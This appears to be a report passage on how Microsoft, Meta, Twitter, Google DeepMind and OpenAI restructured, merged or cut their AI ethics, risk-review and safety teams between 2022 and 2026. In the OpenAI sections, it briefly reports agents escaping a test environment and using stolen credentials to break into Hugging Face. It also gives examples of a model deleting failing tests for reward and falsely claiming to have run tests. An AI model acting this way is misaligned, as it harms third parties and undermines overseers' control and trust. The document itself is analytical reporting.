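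Microsoft's later figures mostly measure activity. The governance sections of its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) and the 2026 edition describe new specialised roles but give no staff total to compare with the 400. The AI Red Team carried out 67 operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company handled more than 450 sensitive-use cases, almost a quarter of all it had received since 2019, and reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features. Microsoft clearly does much more reviewing than it used to, but it is less clear whether it has more reviewers than in 2023, because part of the process now runs automatically.

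The former employees said that Microsoft no longer had a dedicated team to connect its principles with the design of its products. That can be true even though the company added staff, because the new people did different work. By Microsoft's own account, the full-time staff added in 2023 worked on central infrastructure, red teaming and checks before launch. A red-teamer can discover that an image generator produces violent pictures and get the developers to block them, but is less likely to ask whether the product should imitate living artists at all. The three criteria for a sensitive-use review don't clearly cover that question either. A specialist who works with the designers six months earlier can ask it, and hiring more testers would not by itself create a team whose main task is to do so.

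Some former members of the team had moved into design groups, and the champions also advised product staff, so the stronger complaint, that nobody was left to do this work, is exaggerated. Since 2025 the Office of Responsible AI has also run an Emerging Technologies programme, which gives early advice to teams working on features that formal policy doesn't yet cover, such as an AI system's memory of its users. This resembles the old team's work of writing rules where none existed, although the advice now comes from a policy office. The former employees' criticism therefore applies less to Microsoft in 2026 than it did in 2023.

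Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, had visited Microsoft some years earlier and found that it had spread ethical principles throughout the organisation. She told Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, that this was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra team at the centre. Microsoft kept its central policy office and reviewers but gave up a central group that included designers.

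### Meta moves its ethics staff

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, closed two teams with similar names. Fortune (2022) reported in September 2022 that Meta had closed one of them, Responsible Innovation, which looked for possible harm in new products and features. Its members, about two dozen people including engineers and ethicists, consulted Meta's product teams, outside experts and users. Meta said it remained committed to the team's goals and expected most members to do similar work elsewhere in the company, but it didn't guarantee them jobs.

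Meta's Responsible AI team worked on the company's machine-learning systems, including checking whether training data was diverse enough for a model to work well for different groups of people. In November 2023 Meta moved most of the team to its generative AI product group and others to its AI infrastructure group. It said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. Business Insider had reported that the team was already weak by then. An earlier restructuring that year had included layoffs, and the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other departments before it could carry out its ideas.

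Meta thus both split and dismantled the team in 2023. Its members became embedded staff, and no separate team remained to set a common agenda. Meta's assurance that the same people would continue to help is little evidence that they could still choose which problems to study.

### Meta replaces risk reviewers with software

The change to Meta's product reviews affected far more decisions. Before Meta released a new feature or changed an algorithm, reviewers used to ask whether it could violate users' privacy, harm children or spread misleading content. People did nearly all of these reviews, and a product team needed the reviewers' approval to release an update to Meta's billions of users.

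In 2025 Meta began to automate up to 90% of the assessments, according to internal documents described in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025). A product team fills in a questionnaire, and an AI system usually gives an instant decision that lists the risks and the requirements the team must meet. The team then confirms that it has met them and launches. People no longer review projects by default, but they still do so if a project involves new risks or the product team asks for their opinion.

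Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and it audited the software's decisions. That could be consistent with the 90% figure, since most changes to an app are small. But according to the documents, Meta was also considering automated review for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. The software's decision also depends on the product team's answers to the questionnaire. If engineers describe a feature that recommends new contacts to teenagers as a minor change to an existing list, the software may treat it as routine when a human reviewer would have questioned it.

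Zvika Krieger, who directed Responsible Innovation until 2022, said that most engineers and product managers are not privacy experts and that Meta doesn't primarily judge them on privacy. He added that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks", but he thought automation could usefully streamline some reviews. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, argued that a company that wants both speed and quality has to use more AI because there is a limit to how much people can do. But she wanted people to check the systems.

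Microsoft sorts its projects by a similar method. Its employees answer a short set of factual questions, and software then directs them to the relevant requirements, with quality checks on the process. So a company can use a questionnaire without having dismantled its reviews. The main difference is that Microsoft's experts, it says, give guidance on generative AI cases before release, whereas Meta's product teams usually certify their own compliance. At Meta, an audit may catch a mistake only after users have the feature.

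Regulators limit how much of its review work Meta can dismantle. Under an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer-protection agency, it has had to review its products for privacy since 2012. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* quoted Meta as saying that it had invested over $8 billion in its privacy programme. The European Union has stricter rules for online platforms, and an internal announcement left decisions and oversight for the EU with Meta's Irish headquarters. Meta could close Responsible Innovation without replacing it, but it had to keep reviewing privacy, although it could change who did the reviews.

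Meta then cut jobs in October 2025. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reported that Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, told the risk organisation that technology could now handle routine processes. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* put the cuts at more than 100 people and quoted Protti's message that "we don't need as many roles". In his memo, Protti linked the job losses directly to automation. In the spring, Meta had said it was automating the reviews to simplify decisions.

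Meta has also been automating content moderation, which reviews what users post, unlike risk review, which covers what Meta builds. By June 2026 AI did half of the company's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). Meta employees later complained that the software often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, according to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026). Meta replied that in its latest tests its newer systems made on average 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting on violations. Both could be right, because a system can do better than people on average but worse on unusual cases. Unusual cases matter most in product reviews, since one badly judged feature can reach billions of people.

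### Twitter's machine-learning ethics team

Twitter's team, led by the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury, studied the company's own algorithms and published some of its findings. In 2021 it released an audit showing that Twitter's photo-cropping software favoured women over men and white people over Black people. It then held a "bias bounty", a contest that paid outsiders for finding further problems. Twitter largely stopped cropping pictures automatically on phones because it concluded that people were better placed than an algorithm to decide how to crop them. Few ethics teams have such a clear example of their research leading a company to withdraw a feature.

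Elon Musk bought Twitter at the end of October 2022. About a week later, the company dismissed roughly half of its employees, including all but one member of the ethics team, which studied whether Twitter's algorithms were fair, according to press reports. Musk said he had no choice because Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day. He kept a much larger share of the trust and safety department, which enforces the rules on what users may post. Yoel Roth, then its head, said it had lost about 15% of its staff.

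### How far does cost-cutting explain the closures?

All three companies made large general cuts in this period, but the closures do not always coincide with them.

| Closure or cut | General job cuts | What happened to the staff |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, September 2022 | Two months before Meta cut more than 11,000 jobs, about 13% | Meta closed Responsible Innovation and expected most members to find similar work inside the company |
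| Microsoft, October 2022 | Three months before Microsoft announced 10,000 cuts, about 5% | Microsoft transferred most of the ethics and society team |
| Twitter, November 2022 | Twitter dismissed about half of its employees | All but one of the ethics team lost their jobs |
| Microsoft, March 2023 | Part of the 10,000 cuts | The last seven members lost their jobs |
| Meta, November 2023 | Eight months after Meta announced 10,000 further cuts | Meta moved the Responsible AI team to other groups |
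| Meta, October 2025 | The same week as 600 cuts in Meta's AI division | Meta cut more than 100 privacy and risk staff |

Cost-cutting is a plausible explanation for the end of Twitter's team and for the last seven jobs at Microsoft, which closed other whole teams in the same round, including the one behind AltspaceVR, a virtual-reality meeting place (Mackie 2023, *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft*). Cost-cutting explains the transfers much less well, because a company saves no salary by moving an employee between departments. Microsoft had already moved most of the ethics and society team before it announced the 10,000 job cuts, and Montgomery said the reason was the race to release OpenAI's models. Meta's 2023 transfers likewise moved people into generative AI, where the company wanted to grow.

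A company may also cut staff to spend the money on something else. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Meta said in April 2026 it would spend between $125 billion and $145 billion that year, much of it on AI. Meta could afford to employ a hundred risk reviewers, but it had decided that software could do much of their work and that other uses of the money were more valuable.

It is harder to establish whether these companies treated ethics staff worse than other employees. The seven people Microsoft dismissed were all that remained of its ethics and society team, but only about 2% of the nearly 350 people it counted as working on responsible AI, and about 5% of those who did so full time. The company was cutting roughly 5% of its whole workforce, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team while going all out on ChatGPT*. The dismissals can therefore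 support the claim that Microsoft singled out its ethics staff, if only the team is counted, or that it treated them like everyone else, if all full-time responsible AI staff are counted.

Twitter offers the strongest sign of unequal treatment, because its ethics team lost nearly everyone while the company lost half its staff. That would be very unlikely if managers had picked names at random. But companies often cut whole teams at a time, and a layoff that large will eliminate many small teams for reasons unrelated to ethics.

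A fair test of whether companies singled out ethics staff for their work would need the number of such staff immediately before and after each round of cuts, counted by the same definition. It would have to distinguish layoffs from resignations and transfers, and record how much ethics work transferred employees still did. It would also need the same numbers for similar groups that don't bring in revenue directly, such as user research or accessibility. If a company cut 5% of all its employees, but 12% of its user researchers and 12% of its ethics staff, the ethics staff would have fared worse than average, probably because managers regarded them as support staff and not because of what they studied. If it cut 40% of its ethics staff and 12% of its user researchers, that explanation would no longer be enough. Because the teams are so small, the test would need figures from several companies.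 For Meta's 2025 cut, the missing number is the size of the risk organisation before it lost more than 100 people. Shibu gives the company's total of 75,945 employees, which is the wrong comparison.

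## How did Google and DeepMind combine and then divide their responsibility teams?

Since 2023 Google has reorganised its ethics and safety staff mostly by moving them between divisions. In 2024 it moved responsible-AI researchers into Google DeepMind, saying this would bring them closer to the models. In September 2026 it moved a responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs, its lobbying and policy division, saying this would bring its responsibility teams closer to one another.

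### Ethics and safety at DeepMind before the merger

DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, employed ethics and safety researchers before it merged with Google Brain in April 2023. Its safety teams worked on specification, robustness and assurance, according to DeepMind's *We want AI to benefit the world*. For a program that controls an office block's heating, specification means stating its goal so that it saves fuel without leaving people cold. Robustness means the program copes with a broken thermometer, and assurance means engineers can see what it is doing and switch it off. DeepMind also formed an ethics unit in 2017, AFP reported. The unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society, studied how AI affects people and institutions.

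In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis told his staff that DeepMind and Brain would merge. But Google kept its own responsible-AI researchers, whom it had grouped under Marian Croak in 2021, in a third organisation, Google Research. James Manyika, a senior vice president, oversaw them along with work on privacy, quantum computing, health and climate. So for the next year, most of Google's fairness specialists worked outside the laboratory building its most capable models.

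### DeepMind's two councils

Google DeepMind also has two internal councils. According to its *Responsibility & Safety*, the Responsibility and Safety Council assesses the lab's research, projects and outside collaborations against Google's AI principles. In March 2026 its co-chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility. The AGI Safety Council, then led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, deals with the extreme risks that might come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

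If a research team wanted to release an AI assistant that manages email, for example, the first council might ask whether it would leak private messages or serve some users badly. Legg's council would be more interested in whether a much more capable version could deceive the people supervising it. The company says the two councils work closely together.

Google DeepMind publicly names the councils' leaders but not their other members. It says the Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates projects and advises the teams behind them, but does not say the council can stop a project. The council may well be able to do so in practice, because the chief operating officer chairs it. But that power would come from her authority as an executive, and a less senior successor might not have it.

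### The Responsible Innovation team

Google had a separate team, Responsible Innovation, to review products such as Search and the chatbot Bard. Jen Gennai, who had helped write the AI principles, founded it in 2018. Its members included specialists in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. The team also trained volunteers, who spent up to a day a week looking for problems in products. By late 2022, it had 423 volunteers in 98 offices outside the United States.

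Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) describes one review in detail. Google had built two programs, Imagen and Parti, that make pictures from written descriptions. Reviewers saw that people could use them to produce deepfakes, pornography or demeaning stereotypes, so Google blocked all pictures of people, even in internal tests. Employees who tried the programs were disappointed, because competing programs could draw people. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces and used them to show that an existing filter could recognise faces well enough to block photorealistic ones. Google began to allow pictures of people as long as they contained no photorealistic faces.

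This reduced the risk of deepfakes but did nothing about stereotypes. Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match occupations to Western ideas of men's and women's work. Google cited these biases as a reason not to release Imagen at that time. This is Google's own account, but it is still a fairly clear example of ethics objections holding back a product.

A year later Google took a more permissive view. Its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reports that the company weighed the danger of deepfakes and misinformation against the benefit to small businesses that need good pictures, and decided to offer image generation with strict testing and filters. Better filters or competition may explain the change. Fortune had reported in April 2023 that employees complained Google was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up with ChatGPT.

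Google more than doubled its reviews in 2023, to over 500, or about 17 for each of the team's 30 or so members if they had done them all. Google said it reviewed every generative AI project, but Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reported that most product teams did not have to consult Responsible Innovation. Both may be true, because some product divisions had set up their own reviews.

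### The split of January 2024

In January 2024 Gennai suddenly left the team. Sara Tangdall, its lead specialist in AI principles, also left, to join Salesforce. WIRED then reported the split, which left only about three people in the team and moved the rest to trust and safety, the department that fights abuse of Google's services.

Google spokesman Brian Gabriel said the change would strengthen responsible innovation and extend it across the company. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that he would not say who would now carry out the reviews, and that employees did not know. Hundreds of other people at Google worked on overseeing AI, but Responsible Innovation was the most prominent team and covered all the company's core services.

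A plausible practical reason for the change is that Google was adding generative AI to many products at once, and 30 people could not examine each one closely. Trust and safety was a much better-established department, and Gennai had once led user research there. But its staff usually fight abuse, so they might look for ways fraudsters could use an image generator and block them. The Imagen reviewers had also asked whether Google should release the program at all, given how it portrayed people who had done nothing wrong. A former reviewer can still ask that in a new department, but only if her new manager considers it part of the job.

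In 2022 Google moved Responsible Innovation into its Office of Compliance and Integrity to make governance more centralised, and called this a sign of maturity. In 2023 it gave almost the opposite reason for the team's next move, saying it was working to spread the same work across different functions. Either arrangement could be sensible, but moving the team twice in about two years makes it harder for reviewers to know whom to warn and for product managers to know whom to ask.

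The compliance office and trust and safety were both part of global affairs, so the split kept Google's main review staff in that division. The team from DeepMind joined them there in 2026.

### Closer to the models

Google made a larger change on 18 April 2024, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees in a note that Google DeepMind would take over all the large-model building that Google Research still did. Google Research would keep subjects such as algorithms, computing systems and applied science. Pichai also moved the Responsible AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind, to be "closer to where the models are built and scaled".

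Google had a good reason to move its Responsible AI teams out of Google Research. If they had stayed, they would have been studying models that a different division designed, trained and controlled. A fairness researcher who sees a model during training can ask for different data, but one who sees it only afterward can usually do little more than recommend a filter.

Pichai also confirmed that Google had moved other responsibility teams into trust and safety, where it was spending more on testing. He said the two moves would make it clearer who was accountable at each stage. Researchers would work beside the model developers, while trust and safety staff would test the products that used the models.

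| Staff | April 2023 | Late April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI researchers | Google Research | Google DeepMind |
| Responsible Innovation reviewers | Compliance office, in global affairs | Mostly trust and safety, in global affairs |
| DeepMind's own ethics and safety staff | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |

Reuters (2024) described the Responsible AI teams as working on safe AI development, although Croak's centre had worked mainly on ethics. Google DeepMind already had an AGI safety and alignment group, which studied how to keep very capable systems under human control. Unlike the 2021 merger, the 2024 move therefore put ethics and alignment researchers in one laboratory, under chief executive Demis Hassabis.

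Pichai wrote mainly about speed and simpler decisions in his note, and Google justified the move by citing the distance between responsibility staff and models. Google did not present the move as a way to bring ethics and alignment together. Pichai did not say whether the two groups would share a budget or a manager below Hassabis, and he did not mention joint projects, although some of DeepMind's ethics and safety researchers did write papers together.

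### New leadership in August 2026

On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis announced a change of leadership at Google DeepMind (*The next chapter of our AI momentum*, 2026). Hassabis gave up daily management and became chairman of the laboratory and chief scientist of Alphabet, its parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the chief technology officer, took over the laboratory and the development of Gemini. He reports to Pichai and does not have the title of chief executive.

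Google was under pressure at the time. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro, Google's next main model, was months behind its original June launch date. Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, had left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper for Anthropic. Jeff Dean, who had defended Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru's paper in 2020, was leaving to start a company. Google was also concentrating its AI leadership in California, and some London staff left, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026).

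Kavukcuoglu told staff that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed. He also said that his main concern was delivering the plans for Gemini, and that "we must operate with absolute intention and velocity", as quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). The laboratory he had just taken over still included the responsibility team, but three weeks later the press reported that the team would leave.

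The timing suggests that the transfer was connected to the change of leader, but it doesn't prove that Kavukcuoglu wanted the team gone. DIGITIMES described the transfer as part of a wider reorganisation. Google had also been reducing DeepMind's independence for some time, and moving a team into a company-wide division is as consistent with that trend as with the change of leader.

### The move to global affairs

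Erin Woo reported the transfer in the Wall Street Journal, which had seen the internal email announcing it, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). In the team's weapons tests, an expert might ask a model for help with the hardest steps in making a nerve agent, then judge whether the answers would be useful to an attacker. In its psychological studies, a researcher might examine whether a lonely user comes to depend on a chatbot.

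Google's argument that its responsibility teams would have more influence if they were closer together is plausible. Trust and safety staff see how people misuse products after launch, and their reports could help DeepMind's testers decide what to look for next. A larger group may also have more influence in a disagreement with a product division. But in 2024 Google's reasoning was that responsibility staff worked better close to the developers, and its later explanation does not make clear why they no longer needed to be there two years later.

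Staff told their managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, which shows they were willing to leave the team to keep working near the developers. Managers refused, keeping together the team Google needed to continue the tests.

Helen King, the Google DeepMind vice president who leads the team, said its work would not change, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. She said the team would keep its access to DeepMind, its computing resources and the same number of people, and that publishing research outside the company would remain important.

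These assurances partly address the worry about access. With computing time and a copy of the model, the team can run every test it already has. But testers also need to hear about changes that call for a new test. Suppose the Gemini developers decide to let a model run programs overnight without supervision. A tester in the same group might hear about this at lunch and ask what happens if the model finds a password, while one in global affairs might first learn of it from a launch document, when there is much less time to design an experiment. A formal right of access does not replace such conversations, though regular meetings and early notice of new features could replace some of them.

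Independence is harder to judge, because the team had a conflict of interest in either place. At DeepMind it belonged to a laboratory whose head had just made the Gemini schedule his priority. In global affairs its managers don't have to finish a model, but a finding that chatbots harm some teenagers could be very inconvenient for colleagues lobbying against new chatbot rules.

The risk is probably greater for the psychological studies than for the weapons tests. Experts can compare a model's answers about a nerve agent with a standard set in advance, so a bad result would be fairly hard for a manager to explain away. Psychological effects are more open to interpretation, and much of the value of studying them comes from publishing the research. In 2020 Google required researchers to consult policy and public relations staff before studying sensitive topics. The responsibility team now works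 in the division that handles public policy, and King's promise to support publication leaves open who will approve the papers.

### Which safety staff stayed?

Some safety work stayed at Google DeepMind after the transfer. *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, an anonymous summary from Daily News, reports that teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security remained. Other research groups also stayed, since some staff asked to move to them. "Model behaviour" could include alignment research, but the summary does not mention the AGI safety and alignment group. That group is probably still at DeepMind, though this has not been confirmed.

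Google seems to have separated people who assess models from people who develop methods for building them safely. The split did not fall neatly between ethics and safety. The team that left did both kinds of work, while the privacy team stayed, even though privacy is usually considered part of ethics. Alignment researchers are often among those who develop methods because their results can go directly into training, so a laboratory that wants better models has its own reasons to keep them.

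Google reversed its policy on where responsibility work belongs, but it is unclear how many of the researchers who joined DeepMind in 2024 were in the team that left it in 2026. DeepMind already had its own responsibility staff when they arrived, and some researchers may have moved to other groups or left Google in between.

King co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, DeepMind's main internal review body, in March, when she worked inside the laboratory. If she has kept that post after the move, someone from global affairs now helps to lead the council, which would give the transferred team a formal way to question projects. Otherwise, the team has lost its most direct link to decisions about projects. Legg, a DeepMind founder, led the other council, which deals with the extreme risks that alignment researchers study and did not depend on the team that moved.

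Little is publicly known about how the arrangement has worked since September. The press accounts came out in late August, before the transfer, so they describe what staff feared and what King promised. Google says on its public policy site that safety, security and ethics should be part of its work from the earliest research until after launch. To meet that standard, the team in global affairs would have to see new Gemini models while the developers can still change their training.

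## Why has OpenAI repeatedly reorganised its safety teams?

Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI closed three teams that worked on the long-term dangers or the purpose of its technology: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. In July 2026 it put its safety teams under a vice president of research. It also divided the work of a fourth team, Preparedness, though it denies having disbanded the team. OpenAI and its critics have between them given four main reasons for these changes, none of which fits every case: leaders leaving, commercial pressure, rapid growth, and a belief that safety work belongs in model development.

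| Team | Task | Leaders | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, July 2023 to May 2024 | Finding ways to control AI more intelligent than people | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Both leaders left; other research teams took over the work |
| AGI Readiness, until October 2024 | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Miles Brundage | Brundage resigned; the staff went to other departments |
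| Mission Alignment, September 2024 to early 2026 | Promoting the company's mission | Joshua Achiam | Achiam became "chief futurist"; its seven employees went to other teams |
| Preparedness, from late 2023 | Assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models | Aleksander Mądry, then Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | OpenAI divided the work by subject in 2026 and says the team still exists |

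### Superalignment and its computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a safety researcher. The team gave itself four years to find a way to supervise systems much more intelligent than people. Developers usually train a model by having people judge its answers, which works only while those people can tell a good answer from a bad one. A programmer, for example, cannot check a million lines of code that she doesn't understand. The problem of supervising models on work that people can't judge themselves is known as scalable oversight.

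OpenAI also promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then, to be used over the four years. The promise did not cover computing power that OpenAI acquired later. If the company had 100 units in July 2023 and 1,000 three years later, it would still have promised the team only 20, or 2% of the new total. It was still an unusually specific commitment to a safety team.

OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, in May 2024, the same month that Sutskever and Leike left. Leike said publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* cites a Fortune report that the team never got the computing power it had been promised. The promise ran for four years, so OpenAI could perhaps have argued that it had planned to deliver most of the computing power later. After disbanding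 the team, it could have kept the promise only by giving the same amount to whoever continued the work.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, answered the criticism in a joint post, reproduced in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*. They cited the company's Preparedness Framework, its procedure for handling serious risks. They also wrote that future systems would increasingly act for their users, and that delivering these systems safely would require "an enormous amount of foundational work", including on scalable oversight. They therefore agreed with Leike that the problem was important and unsolved, but did not explain in this passage why a dedicated team was no longer the right way to work on it.

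John Schulman, another co-founder, led OpenAI's alignment work after Leike but left for Anthropic in August, becoming the third leader of alignment research to leave in about three months. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that he could not speak for everyone who had resigned, but suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and not ready for the consequences. He also described a "chilling effect" on employees who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said that communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what they could publish. Google's ethics researchers had made a similar complaint four years earlier. Kokotajlo said his own worries began before November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and soon rehired him, and three directors focused on AGI safety lost their seats.

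### AGI Readiness

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the rest of the world could cope with much more capable AI. If a future model could run a firm's computer systems for a month without supervision, an alignment researcher would ask whether the model does what the firm wants. A readiness adviser would also ask who pays if it damages a customer's records, and whether any regulator would know it was in use.

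Miles Brundage, the team's leader, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its staff, including some economic researchers, to other departments. Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving.

Brundage's departure note criticised AI companies in general more than OpenAI in particular. Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying that they do not give safety the attention it deserves, partly because a company's interests differ from society's. He added that companies find it hard to make credible commitments about safety or to verify each other's. If one laboratory spends three extra months testing a model, for example, its rivals cannot easily tell how careful the tests were, so each company has reason to suspect that the others are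 saving time, and to do the same. Brundage thought regulation could help. He also warned that treating AI as a contest with China would make corner-cutting more likely, whereas Altman favoured competition.

Brundage wrote that this corner-cutting affected both efforts to prevent harmfully biased or false answers and investment in preventing catastrophes. Ethics researchers usually emphasise the biased answers and safety researchers the catastrophes, but by his account the same competition harms the work of both. Reorganising the two groups can't do much about that competition, whether they share a department or not.

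### What Mission Alignment did

Altman announced the Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024, the same day that chief technology officer Mira Murati and two researchers announced they were leaving. The team was meant to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. In early 2026 the company closed the team and transferred its seven employees. Achiam, its leader, stayed at the company as chief futurist until he resigned in July.

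The Mission Alignment team's name has caused confusion. Gizmodo, for example, wrote that the team seemed to be the successor to Superalignment. An alignment researcher might train a model to admit that it skipped a test instead of pretending to have run it. Someone promoting the mission might explain to new employees what the company has promised the public, or ask whether a planned product is consistent with that promise. The two jobs require different skills and very different amounts of computing power.

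OpenAI closed its alignment research team in 2024, but Mission Alignment, which it closed in 2026, was a different kind of team. Alignment research continued elsewhere in the company. Mia Glaese was head of alignment when OpenAI put her in charge of its safety teams in July 2026, and Stan reported that the safety systems group under Johannes Heidecke had also worked on aligning models. The end of Mission Alignment is therefore weak evidence of how much alignment research OpenAI was doing, but it left the company without a team devoted to its mission as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

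### Preparedness before the 2026 dispute

OpenAI set up Preparedness in late 2023 to track and reduce catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. Unlike Superalignment, which had worked on systems that did not yet exist, Preparedness tested models that OpenAI was about to sell. Its first framework covered cyberattacks, persuasion, models acting on their own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a biological test, staff might measure how much a model helps an untrained person plan the production of a dangerous virus. If the model helped too much, OpenAI would need stronger safeguards before releasing it.

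The Preparedness team changed leaders twice in its first sixteen months. In July 2024 OpenAI moved its head, the MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning without announcing it. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him, and Tejal Patwardhan managed the daily work. By April 2025 Candela had also stepped down and joined a team working on health care. He called himself an intern there because he was returning to writing code after years in management.

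A spokesperson then said that OpenAI had recently restructured its safety organisation. Several teams now did the preparedness work, each focusing on a subject such as model capabilities, evaluations or safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees, took charge of governance, including deciding which safeguards a model needed. Sandhini Agarwal chaired it, and the company planned to change the chair every year to get fresh views without losing experience.

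An advantage of this arrangement is that when a tester finds that a model can write working malware, someone other than the tester's own manager decides what to do. But another former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures had been so compartmentalised that it was hard to know what the company had promised or who was doing it. Spreading the tests among more teams could make that worse unless the committee tracked them well.

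The Financial Times also reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI replied that its practices were still very rigorous and that such descriptions were not very fair. The same week, it published a new version of its framework. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, was happy overall to see an update but objected that OpenAI had quietly dropped a promise to test versions of its models that had been given extra training in risky subjects such as biological engineering. These tests matter because a model that answers a question about viruses badly could answer it well after an attacker has trained it on specialist papers.

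OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations on critical safety decisions. Its original members included five of the company's research and security leaders, among them Mądry and Schulman. By April 2025, only two of the five still had the same or similar jobs, Altman had left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a board member and professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had become its chair. The committee gave OpenAI some continuity while its teams changed. An outside chair may find it easier to disagree with the chief executive, but Kolter still depends on employees to tell him what they have found.

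### The merger of safety and research

In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff about the merger that put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, already a vice president of research and head of alignment. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under her.

Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety systems, told staff the same week that he was leaving. He had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and taken over the job in 2024, when Lilian Weng left. His staff worked on alignment, systems that use written rules to reward a model during training, and tests for dangerous abilities.

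Chen gave two reasons for the merger. In a memo quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), he wrote that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them after much shorter intervals, so coordinating safety work had become harder than ever. He also told Wired that safety work should be part of developing the most advanced models and have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

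A model might learn to delete failing software tests because it gets a reward when no test fails. If safety staff find this a week before launch, they can block some of the behaviour or ask for an expensive delay. If they find it during training, they can change the reward. Glaese has authority over people who work on both problems and could make such a change quickly.

Glaese could also settle a disagreement between research and safety without anyone outside her department hearing about it. Before the merger, a safety manager who thought a model needed another month could take the argument to an executive above both groups. Now the argument may end with Glaese, who is responsible for research progress as well as safety. She may well side with safety, and her background in alignment is some reason to expect her to take it seriously. Safety staff could also complain to the Safety Advisory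 Group or the board's committee, if they can do so without her approval.

By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Chen's case for integrating safety with research would be stronger if OpenAI had explained what the first attempt achieved and why it needed another, though companies sometimes have to repeat a reorganisation because they have grown.

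### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut down its Preparedness team at the end of July. The timing looked especially bad for OpenAI because a few weeks earlier a swarm of its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

OpenAI denied the Financial Times report, but the newspaper did not withdraw it. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all of whom reported to Jain.

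The two sides agree on how OpenAI divided the work but disagree over whether these people still form a team. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that nobody appears to have lost a job, and OpenAI has not said it stopped any of the tests. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI saw the change as streamlining before selling shares to the public. In its later denial, OpenAI described only the reporting lines.

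OpenAI had said in April 2025 that several teams were already doing the preparedness work, so in July 2026 it may have been completing a division it had begun more than a year earlier. If so, the change was less dramatic than the word "disbanded" suggests. The continued use of the name would also be less reassuring, because the name had stayed in use after the first division but did not indicate how the staff worked together.

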